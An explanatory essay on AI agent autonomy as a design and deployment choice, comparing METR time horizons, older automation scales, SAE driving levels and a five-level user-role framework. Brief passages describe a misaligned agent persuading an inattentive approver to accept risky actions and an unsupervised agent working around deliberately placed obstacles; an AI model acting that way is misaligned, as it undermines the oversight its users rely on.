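# Autonomy as a deployment choice separable from AI capability

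## What capability, agency and autonomy mean for AI agents

An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that uses tools to take actions in an environment, such as a computer or a website. Its autonomy is the extent to which it operates without its user's involvement. A coding agent's autonomy can vary widely even when the model, tools and request stay the same. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it might show the programmer each command and wait for approval before running it, or it might read files, edit code and run tests for hours and report at the end. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, users must approve each action by default but can switch to full auto-approval, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

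Some researchers conclude from cases like this that people choose an agent's autonomy when they design and deploy it, and that a more capable model does not in itself make an agent more autonomous. Whether they are right depends partly on what "capability", "agency" and "autonomy" mean, and the field uses these terms loosely.

### The parts of an agent

"Agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. Read strictly, OpenAI's wording would exclude a coding agent that asks before every command, since it accomplishes very little independently. A definition that leaves the degree of independence open is more useful here. *Levels of Autonomy for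 AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system, including one or more AI models, that operates within an environment and takes actions in it.

An AI agent has four parts. The model reads the task and produces the next step. The tools are functions that carry out these steps, such as running code, searching the web or sending a message. Software called a scaffold passes the model's output to the tools and returns the results, repeating this until the model stops. Permissions determine which tools, files and accounts the agent can reach, and which actions need a person's approval.

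In the coding example, the two settings differ in only one step of this loop. After the model proposes a command, the scaffold checks whether the permissions require the user's consent. If they do, the scaffold shows an approval prompt, where the user can allow or refuse the command. Otherwise, it runs the command immediately.

### Telling the three terms apart

Capability is what a system can do when tested, and researchers usually measure it by success on a set of tasks. Agency is the reach of a system's actions, which depends largely on the tools and access that people give it. Philosophers commonly use the word more broadly, to mean the capacity to act intentionally. Feng and colleagues start from this broad sense, in which an agent forms an intention and carries it out, and they read "intention" loosely enough to cover software. But their examples depend on the system's ability to carry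 out an intention, and therefore on its tools.

Two of those examples show that agency and autonomy can vary separately. The first is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of arithmetic with nobody watching. Its autonomy is high, but its agency is low because it can only calculate. The second agent has many tools but deliberately asks its user for feedback before going further. It has higher agency than the calculator agent because it can do far more, but lower autonomy because it relies on its user's feedback to proceed.

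Agency and autonomy are easy to confuse because permissions affect both. A company that withholds the password to its live servers from a coding agent reduces the agent's agency. If the company provides the password but requires an engineer to approve each change, the agent keeps its agency but loses autonomy. Withholding the password also prevents damage from a careless approval, whereas requiring approval does not.

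Capability and agency are harder to separate. Testers run a model together with a scaffold and tools, so an agent that loses its web browser will do worse on research tasks even though the model has not changed. Feng and colleagues therefore keep the model, tools and environment fixed when showing autonomy varying alone. They add that an agent's capability and autonomy may not match. An agent that does well on benchmarks may have to consult its user before each action, while a much weaker one may run unattended on simple, narrow tasks.

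Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. Low autonomy by their definition therefore does not guarantee human oversight. In their example, a chatbot passes a person's medical question to a specialist agent, which makes the chatbot the specialist's user. If the specialist keeps going back to the chatbot with questions, the specialist has low autonomy, even though no human takes part in the exchange.

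Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, rather than defining it by the user's involvement. They treat it as one of five dimensions of "agenticness." An agent has this capacity even when it isn't allowed to use it. In this sense, the coding agent is equally autonomous with its approval prompts on or off, and a better model is likely to be more autonomous. This usage is legitimate, but it makes autonomy a kind of capability, so the two cannot be separated. Some apparent disagreement about whether they are separable is probably disagreement about what "autonomy" means.

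### The time horizon, a measure of capability

The best-known measure of agents' capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times usually serves as the task's length. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. With the curve's two parameters written out, it has this form:

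P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b × (log t − log h)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the horizon, and b is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. This is an average over tasks that can differ widely. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

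*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure. At the time, leading models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Both numbers are now far out of date. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and horizons had been doubling every four months before it.

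The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis and included the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the data allow for a systematic error in the human times that would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to work out how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

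Success on checkable tasks is also weak evidence of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

### Why the horizon does not measure time left alone

A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult an agent's tasks are, measured by how long they would take a human. METR explains in its FAQ that the figure does not mean an agent can be left running overnight. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task at the horizon may take an agent a small fraction of the 16 hours. A better model may have a longer horizon and finish the same work even sooner.

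The tests also involve no back-and-forth with a human, which METR (2026) notes as a limitation of the measure. The measure therefore doesn't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. In effect, the tests hold autonomy constant, at a very high level, and vary the difficulty of the work. They measure capability only under that condition, and a company that deploys the same model can still require approval before every command.

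A 50% success rate is a poor basis for delegating a whole task. According to the note, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the output is hard to check. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complex, and each will take more labour to fix.

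Records of actual use show much shorter times. Anthropic compared METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with stretches of work in Claude Code, where even the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Anthropic took this as a sign that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because METR's figure measures human labour, while the Claude Code figure measures elapsed machine time. Anthropic itself disclaims, in a footnote, any attempt to reason across the two.

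### Permitted and exercised autonomy

What an agent is allowed to do alone can differ from what it does alone, so two terms are needed. Permitted autonomy is how far the design, settings and rules of a deployment allow an agent to work without human involvement. Exercised autonomy is how far the agent in fact does so in a given use. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user, so their definition concerns permitted autonomy. Anthropic's study examines exercised autonomy. It describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment and concludes that the model, the user and the product construct it together.

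Exercised autonomy often falls short of what the settings permit. Even after a programmer turns on full auto-approval, the agent may stop to ask which of two designs the programmer prefers, or the programmer may see it heading the wrong way and interrupt. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so exercised autonomy depends partly on the model's training. A model that rarely asks would likely exercise more autonomy under the same settings.

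An agent can also be largely autonomous in practice when its deployment formally permits almost no autonomy. A user who must approve every command may click "allow" each time without reading. The user then contributes almost nothing, even though the session log would show a person approving every step.

Permitted autonomy is easier to establish than exercised autonomy, because people can check a product's settings and an employer's rules before the agent has done anything. Exercised autonomy can be observed only in use, and only imperfectly. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but it sees mostly isolated actions when other companies build agents on its models. An agent that looks autonomous in those records may have a human reviewing its work at a later step.

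### Two forms of the question

Autonomy is separable from capability in principle if people can choose different levels of autonomy while capability stays fixed. It is separable in practice if greater capability does not by itself raise the level of autonomy that people choose or that agents exercise.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is separable from capability in principle. They describe one agent, with the same model, tools, environment and request, at five levels of autonomy named after the user's role, from operator to observer. They grant that capability may affect an agent's autonomy, but maintain that developers can also design autonomy independently. Their definition makes this easier to argue, because it makes autonomy depend on what designers intend, which designers can presumably change.

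Autonomy can be separable from capability in principle but not in practice. Suppose a team of programmers starts with a coding agent that gets one command in five wrong. They read every approval prompt because that takes less work than fixing the mistakes. A year later, a new model gets only one command in five hundred wrong, and the team turns the prompts off because they have become a nuisance. The team made this choice freely and could reverse it at any time, so the agent's autonomy is still separable from its capability in principle, but they made it because the model improved. If most teams do the same, autonomy will rise with capability across the industry, even though each team remains free to choose how much autonomy its agent has.

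One product with a working settings menu is enough to show that autonomy can be separated from capability in principle, at least for that product. Whether the two are separate in practice depends on what people do over time, so testing it requires records of how settings, approvals and interruptions change as models improve. These records are hard to interpret because users also gain experience and take on different tasks over the same period.

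## How earlier scales divided work between people and machines

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers decades before language models existed. One early setting was the sea floor, where by the 1970s divers were reaching their depth limits, crewed submersibles cost far more than uncrewed ones, and nobody could build a robot that could do varied jobs alone. The practical choice was a teleoperator, a machine with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance, with a computer doing part of the work. In one experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could program an arm to grip a nut, turn it, pull, and repeat until the nut came free, and could take back control at any point by pulling on the control stick.

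*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) includes a ten-level scale of automation that became the model for many later ones. At level 1, the person makes every decision and gives the computer a finished instruction. At level 3, the computer finds the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore. At level 5, it picks an action and carries it out if the person approves, which is how a coding agent with approval prompts works. At level 6, it announces the action early enough for the person to stop it. At level 7, it does the whole job and must report afterwards. At level 10, it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

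These levels describe who chooses, who must consent and who hears about the result, not how well the computer chooses. An owner can run an unreliable program at level 7 or keep an excellent one at level 3 for years. The steps between levels are also uneven. The computer acts just as independently at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in whether the person always learns what it did, learns on request, or learns when the computer decides to report.

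### Four stages of a task

A single level of automation does not show which part of a job the machine is doing. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) let the level differ across four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They offered the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

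Suppose an online shop's checkout page fails, and an AI agent helps the engineer on call. The agent gathers information by pulling error logs and recent code changes from every server as soon as the failure starts. At a lower setting, it would fetch only the logs the engineer asked for. The agent then analyses this information by comparing the time of the first error with the list of changes, and reports that an update to the payment code is the likely cause. For the decision, it offers two remedies, undoing the update or restarting the database, and recommends the first. This way of dividing the decision is about level 3 on the older scale. The engineer acts by typing the command.

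In this arrangement the machine does nearly all of the gathering and analysis, some of the deciding and none of the acting. The shop could instead have the engineer diagnose the fault and the agent carry out a long recovery procedure alone. The engineer's job is quite different in the two arrangements, though both could be called half automated. Even with only three settings for each of the four stages, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible arrangements, far more than a ten-point scale can describe.

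The example also shows that control over the final stage can be weaker than it looks. The engineer who types the command relies on the agent's choice of logs and its diagnosis. If the agent missed a server, the engineer may well undo the wrong update despite having full authority over that step.

Research on automation gives some guidance about which stages to automate. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), AI that improves people's understanding of events will be the most useful and the least likely to leave them "out of the loop" (poorly aware of the situation and slow to take over). AI that improves decisions may also help if people can easily understand the basis for its advice. By that standard, the shop's choice is sensible if the engineer can check the diagnosis against the logs.

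### Driving levels and the manufacturer's intent

The most familiar scale today is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes it as J3016, and the US road-safety regulator has adopted its categories. Each level specifies how the automation and the person divide the driving.

| SAE level | What the feature does while switched on | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drive throughout |
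| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and supervise the feature |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and step in when necessary, with or without a warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Stay ready to take over when the system asks or clearly fails |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and brings the car to safety if something goes wrong | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
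| 5 | Does the same wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

The person's duties change most between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, the driver must keep watching for hazards the car misses, such as a cyclist, even after an hour without touching the brake. Level 3 drivers can look away from the road until the car signals them to take over.

Under J3016, manufacturers assign a feature's level according to how they intend the finished product to work, not by a test score. A prototype robotaxi with an employee ready to grab the wheel is still Level 4 if the company is designing it to drive without that employee. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 system for traffic jams.

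Under this rule, a very capable system sold as driver assistance can have a lower level than a less capable system. A car that crosses a busy city day after day without a correction from its driver is still Level 2 if the manufacturer designed it for a driver who supervises at all times. A shuttle that drives slowly around one fixed campus route, and can stop safely by itself when a sensor fails, is Level 4. The car can handle far more traffic situations, but its level is lower because its driver has more to do. The manufacturer could install the same driving software in a Level 2 car and a Level 4 taxi, if the software and the vehicle were good enough for both.

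A manufacturer can honestly give a feature a lower level than the feature could support, but it cannot honestly design a feature for Level 4 if the car has no way to reach safety without a person. Capability therefore sets the highest level a careful manufacturer can choose.

Design intent determines only how much autonomy a car is permitted. If the driver of the capable Level 2 car stops watching the road, the car is in effect driving alone, but it is still classified as Level 2. A manufacturer may also prefer the lower level because it leaves the driver with the duty to watch and perhaps much of the blame. Drivers may not know what that duty is. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports that consumers are often confused about what the automation in their cars can do, and proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". The owner of the capable Level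 2 car is driving. Level 3 is harder to classify because the person is riding until the car signals them to take over, and driving a few seconds later.

Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, adds that the SAE levels do not address safety. Drivers who let a car manage minor hazards get less practice but remain responsible for the complex emergencies it cannot handle. Kaber worries that their skill at handling moderately difficult hazards may fade before engineers automate the response to them. Kaber had earlier drafted a more detailed version of the driving levels. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that this version gives the person at Level 3 more to do than the SAE's does, particularly in navigation and in monitoring the road and the system.

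### Separate scales for performance and autonomy

The scales for teleoperators and cars grade the division of work and have no separate grade for ability. *Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has a scale for each. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. On the performance scale, an "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system is at least at the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system is at least at the 99th, and a "superhuman" system is better than everyone. Morris and colleagues rate narrow systems, such as chess programs, separately from general ones.

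Their autonomy scale has six levels, named after the AI's role:

- **No AI:** a person does everything.
- **Tool:** a person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts of it.
- **Consultant:** the AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it.
- **Collaborator:** the person and the AI work together as equals and coordinate their goals.
- **Expert:** the AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does some subtasks.
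- **Agent:** the AI is fully autonomous.

In this scale, "agent" refers only to the top level, a much narrower meaning than in ordinary use. A coding agent that waits for approval before each command would rank well below that level. Feng and colleagues later named their five levels after the user's role, so "consultant" refers to a person in their scheme but to an AI in this one.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits the framework with stating autonomy's role exactly. Autonomy describes how people and the system interact, and a system needs no particular level of it to count as general or expert. A system that reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults is a virtuoso even if nobody lets it act alone. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, describe the same framework as one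 in which autonomy is "a central axis of both capability and risk", which blurs the distinction between autonomy and capability.

Morris and colleagues connect the two scales by arguing that progress in capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy. They list the performance at which each level becomes possible and then likely. Full autonomy, for example, becomes possible with a general system of virtuoso performance and likely with a superhuman one. They add that people may still prefer a lower level, for safety or other reasons. Even with fully self-driving cars on sale, they note, people might want an ordinary car to teach a learner, hold a driving test, enjoy the drive, or cope with weather in which the sensors fail.

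"Unlocks" makes more sense as a judgement about when a role becomes workable, much as a car needs a way to reach safety before its design can honestly be called Level 4. More autonomy is already possible at lower capability levels. People let simple programs run unattended, and a programmer can switch off a coding agent's approval prompts whether or not the model is a virtuoso at anything. Even as a judgement about workability, the claim relies on loosely defined thresholds. *Definitional alignment* notes that the link between human percentiles and levels needs further specification, and that Google DeepMind has no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Experts who disagree about whether a system has reached the virtuoso level will also disagree about whether it has unlocked full autonomy.

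The framework treats autonomy as separable from capability in principle, since people can choose any level below the one that capability has unlocked. In practice the separation may be weaker, because describing an autonomy level as "likely" once systems reach a given performance implies that people will tend to adopt that level when it becomes available.

### Objections to a single scale

In its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon its debate over how to define levels of autonomy. The board objected to levels themselves because they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with its operators, and because they imply that one fixed level applies to a whole mission. An uncrewed aircraft might fly itself between two points while its operators decide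 where to aim the camera and whether to fire a weapon, and this division of work might change on the way home.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems*, Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) call it a myth that autonomy has only one dimension. They separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control, which is close to the distinction between capability and permitted autonomy. A single scale might give the same middle rating to a capable machine under tight control, which wastes its ability, and a weak machine left to act freely, which invites accidents. They also call it a myth that levels give a sound scientific basis for planning the development of autonomous systems. Developers who plan to move from one level to the next count every removal of a person as progress, even when it makes the system worse.

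Both criticisms are compatible with the idea that autonomy is separable from capability, and the one by Bradshaw and colleagues relies on something like it. They reject using one number for several things that can vary independently.

Several airlines had written policies that ranked cockpit automation in rigid levels, according to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration cited in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. With experience, some of them concluded that no such ranking existed. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that cannot be ranked from less automation to more. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

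Oil drilling supplies weaker evidence. At a 2014 workshop, a chief software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone in the room found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. A show of hands proves little, and the airlines' decision to give up the levels is stronger evidence because they had trained crews under them first.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that a system's level of automation predicts how well people will work with it. In 2014, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues had found that routine performance improves as the degree of automation rises. But most of the experiments took place in laboratories, and only four used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four and added their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator.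 Most of the correlations in this small group of experiments were zero. In the nuclear experiment, the degree of automation had no correlation with task performance or workload, but it had a perfect rank correlation with the operators' awareness of the situation.

Some of these zeros may come from experiments too small to detect a real difference, because the method ranked outcomes by whether the differences between them were statistically significant. Five experiments cannot establish that levels have no effect on professionals, but they give designers little evidence for applying the student results to a power station or a cockpit.

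### Levels as a design aid

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to a 2018 article by Kaber, who shares many of their complaints about the evidence but wants to keep the scales. As they report it, Kaber argues that levels are handy, that specialists have nothing better to offer designers, and that nobody should discard them without a replacement. He would rather make them more detailed by describing how people respond at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that 65 years of unreliable predictions point to a faulty concept, which more detail will not repair. Their case is strong against using levels for prediction, but weaker against the more modest use of listing the ways a designer could split the work.

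Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model he developed with Parasuraman and Sheridan. He argues that both simplifying and elaborating the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. The simplification combines stage and level into a "degree of automation", which rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. This makes it possible to rank systems again but loses some of the detail that the four stages added.

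According to Kaber, Mica Endsley, another leading researcher in the field, also thinks levels are useful, but as one variable in a wider model that includes the interface and how people monitor the system. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* presents the level as a design choice that can change over time for a given task. This partly answers the Defense Science Board's objection about whole missions, but it doesn't solve the airlines' problem, which was that the combinations had no order.

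Sheridan was more doubtful than either of them. In a comment that EE World quotes, he argued that a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", and that large systems would still depend mostly on experience, art and trial and error. Kaber's later advice is similarly modest. He suggests using a level scale at the start of a project to identify feasible divisions of work, and his own more descriptive levels during detailed design. He recommends combining them with several other methods at both stages.

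Neelam Naikar, one of the critics whom Kaber summarises, objected that levels describe "who does what" and leave out "who can do what". This is a serious gap for a designer who wants work to pass flexibly between a person and a machine. The objection also bears on whether autonomy is separate from capability, because the scales were meant to describe how work was divided rather than what each party could do.

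Level scales are now used in tools for governing AI agents, where the same weakness can return. Liu and colleagues designed ARC to help organisations rate the risk of the agents they build. Organisations give each agent an autonomy level on Feng and colleagues' scale and score it on twelve dimensions of risk, which include autonomy again, how many systems the agent can reach, and whether people can undo its actions. But under ARC's rules, any agent at the top autonomy level is high risk, whatever its other scores. An unsupervised agent that does arithmetic in the background would presumably get the same rating as one that moves a bank's money.

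## Five levels of autonomy defined by the user's role

ARC uses a scale from Feng and colleagues with five user roles. From the least autonomous agent to the most, the roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

| Level and user's role | Who plans and who acts | When the agent turns to the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | Before any action the user has not requested | Direct the whole task |
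| 2. Collaborator | Both plan, and each does a share of the work | Often, about progress and obstacles | Edit the plan and the agent's work, and take over at any point |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work | When it needs expertise, preferences or missing information | Comment, request changes and pause the agent |
| 4. Approver | The agent plans and acts | Only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approve or refuse, supply passwords, and choose in advance what needs approval |
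| 5. Observer | The agent plans and does everything | Never | Read the logs and shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the five levels by showing how one agent could handle the same request at each level. Its model is about as good as OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which operates ordinary programs through the screen as a person would. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares a computer with its user. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The five versions are sketches of what could happen, not claims about the best way to build each level.

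### One research report at five levels

At Level 1, the user is an operator and directs all the work on the report. The user decides to read published studies first and look for data later. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries. It summarises a study when the user clicks a button and finds related literature when the user highlights a concept. Later, the user opens a code editor to analyse some datasets, and the agent suggests code completions.

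At Level 1, the agent leaves planning to the user, even though it may be able to plan the whole project. The user also decides questions of judgement, such as which of two data sources is more reliable. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes expert work, where an unsupervised mistake could do serious damage or leave it unclear who is accountable, and for people learning a skill. One difficulty for developers is that even small suggestions involve some planning. An agent that proposes five search queries has already influenced the direction of the research.

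At Level 2, the user is a collaborator and starts by directly editing a plan the agent has drafted. In the example, the agent reads and summarises the reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. They work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document, where the user can rewrite anything the agent has written. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who instructs it to skip that article. If the agent keeps repeating the same search or cites papers that do not exist, the user can take over and finish that part alone.

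Level 2 needs a way for the user and agent to pass control back and forth, and a shared view of progress. It involves more communication than any other level. It suits tasks the agent can only partly do, and tasks where people benefit from doing some of the work themselves, such as translation for language learners. But the agent may be busy with its own share when the user wants help, and new users do not yet know which parts they can safely hand over. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, at this level.

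At Level 3, the user is a consultant and the agent takes charge. The agent plans a broad literature review, a closer reading of a few studies, a set of research questions, and a search for data to answer them. The user wants to see the questions before any data analysis, so the agent drops the data search from its plan. As it works, it asks the user which areas to explore further and checks its references with them. It collects its findings in a document that the user can comment on but not freely edit. The user can also pause the agent, ask it to redo a step, and let it continue.

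At Level 3, the agent needs to collect the user's opinions and expertise, so "approve" and "reject" buttons are not enough. It also has to ask at the right time. A question about the direction of the research is more useful before the agent has read forty papers than afterwards. Feng and colleagues expect that the agent may need a training period with its user, in which the agent has more to learn than the user. They write less about the uses of this level than about those of the others, but it seems best for long tasks where the user has knowledge or preferences the agent could not guess. One of their examples of a Level 3 agent is Google's Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports.

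At Level 4, the user is an approver and hears from the agent much less. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but does not ask for comments on it. It asks for passwords to the databases that need them and ignores any other articles it cannot open. It chooses the datasets itself and consults the user only when an analysis tool requires an access key. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Before writing the report, it proposes an informal bullet-point document and asks the user to confirm.

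This level suits tasks with many small decisions, where a wrong choice does little harm and making every choice would tire the user. Storing the user's passwords adds a security risk. It can also be hard for the agent to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and the user must keep reading the requests. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept risky actions.

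At Level 5, the user is an observer who submits the request and receives a finished report with code and charts. The agent changes its plan while reading, downloads government data, writes and runs the analysis, and revises the document several times. The user can follow this in the activity logs and stop everything with an emergency switch, but cannot correct one mistaken step and let the rest continue.

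Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps. They think it may be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's mistakes cannot affect the outside world, or for work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. The second case is more worrying, because a user who cannot follow the work will also struggle to tell from the logs when to press the switch.

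### The boundaries between roles

Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in whether the user can take over. A collaborator (Level 2) who dislikes a paragraph rewrites it, while a consultant (Level 3) comments on it and waits for the agent to try again. This difference matters most when the agent is failing, because if the agent misunderstands the comment, the consultant can only comment again or pause the agent.

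This boundary depends on the interface more than on the model. In the running example, the user and the agent share a computer, so a user who is supposed to be a consultant could open the document and type unless the developer locks it. Feng and colleagues hedge the boundary, writing that at Level 3 there "may be no mechanism" for taking control.

Consultants have more chance than approvers to introduce new ideas. Before writing the report, a Level 3 agent asks what the user wants from it, and the user may mention something the agent had not considered. A Level 4 agent has already chosen bullet points and asks the user to approve or reject them. The distinction is slightly blurred, because an approver who rejects the bullet points in the example can still express a preference by choosing from a list of other formats. The approver also decides beforehand which actions need approval, which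 may affect the work more than any later answer.

A Level 5 agent's user is an observer who cannot answer its questions, so the agent has to deal with obstacles alone. At a login page, a Level 4 agent asks for the password, while a Level 5 agent keeps trying different solutions or changes its approach to avoid the page. This persistence is useful when the obstacle is a broken link, but it could be dangerous when someone put the obstacle there on purpose.

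Very few agents would count as Level 5 under a strict reading of the definition. A Level 5 user cannot give input during the work, but a user who can stop an agent can usually also give it a new request. Someone who stops the report agent after an hour and restarts it with better instructions has steered it, though the hour's work is lost.

### Cases that fit the levels badly

An agent that needs approval for every step is hard to classify. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code was such an agent by default for a long time, so users could not start a large task and walk away. The user of such an agent is an approver, which is the user's role at Level 4. But a Level 4 agent contacts its user only about obstacles and consequential actions, and Feng and colleagues list approval before actions among the controls of Level 1.

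Level 1 does not quite fit either, because an operator does the planning. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and then approves its commands one by one, the agent does most of the planning, as it would at Level 4, but needs consent as it would at Level 1. The framework has no rule for deciding which matters more. A low rating is probably better, since the definition of autonomy concerns the user's involvement and this user is involved constantly, but it would misrepresent who is directing the work. The case fits easily at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's older scale.

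The rating also depends on what counts as a step. If the agent writes a script to change fifty files and asks permission to run it, the user approves all fifty changes at once. An agent that asks about each change would need fifty approvals for the same result.

The levels become harder to interpret when the user is another AI. Suppose a person sends the request for the economic report to a managing agent, which divides up the work and tells a search agent exactly what to look for. The search agent acts only on instruction, so it is at Level 1, with the managing agent as its operator. If the managing agent never consults the person, it is at Level 5. Someone who saw only the search agent's rating might think a person was directing the research. Anyone reporting a rating therefore needs to specify which user it refers to.

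Some of the reasons for choosing a low level also disappear when the user is an AI. A managing agent doesn't need to practise its research skills, and making it the operator does not make a person accountable for the result. But other reasons replace these. Feng and colleagues observe that if every agent in a system were at Level 1, all of them would be waiting for instructions. If every agent were at Level 5, they might communicate so little that people would find the system hard to steer, debug or audit. The researchers expect better results from a mixture of levels, or from many Level 2 agents working together.

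The framework defines Level 5 by what the user is able to do, so an agent stays at Level 5 even if its observer never reads the logs. But the logs and the off-switch protect nobody unless someone is watching. If the report agent downloads the wrong dataset in the first ten minutes and nobody reads the log, it can build the whole analysis on that dataset.

If an approver walks away at Level 4, work stops the next time the agent needs permission, whereas an observer's absence changes nothing. Level 4 therefore gives some protection when the user is absent, as long as the agent recognises when it should ask, but little when a careless user is present and approves everything.

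Different stages of a task can also be at different levels, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens found with earlier kinds of automation. A user might write the research questions alone (Level 1), comment from time to time while the agent reviews the literature (Level 3), and have no way to intervene while it cleans the data (Level 5). Averaging these to Level 3 would wrongly suggest that the agent consults the user about the data.

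Level 2 covers some tasks divided between the user and the agent, because collaborators are supposed to split the work. In the running example, the agent reads the reports and the user analyses the data. But a collaborator can also intervene in the agent's share of the work at any time. If the user cannot do this while the agent cleans the data, calling the whole arrangement a collaboration hides the fact that this stage has the least supervision.

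### Thirty products rated by level

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) used the levels to rate 30 agents that are real products. The second author, Kevin Feng, also led the work on the five levels, so the Index is not an independent test of them.

The team used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and then screened them. To qualify, a product had to be publicly available, work with little configuration, and handle general tasks. The last requirement excluded agents that could only write code, but Claude Code qualified because it can do other work through code. A product also had to attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. It had to reach at least Level 2 as well, so the Index cannot show how common low autonomy is among all AI products.

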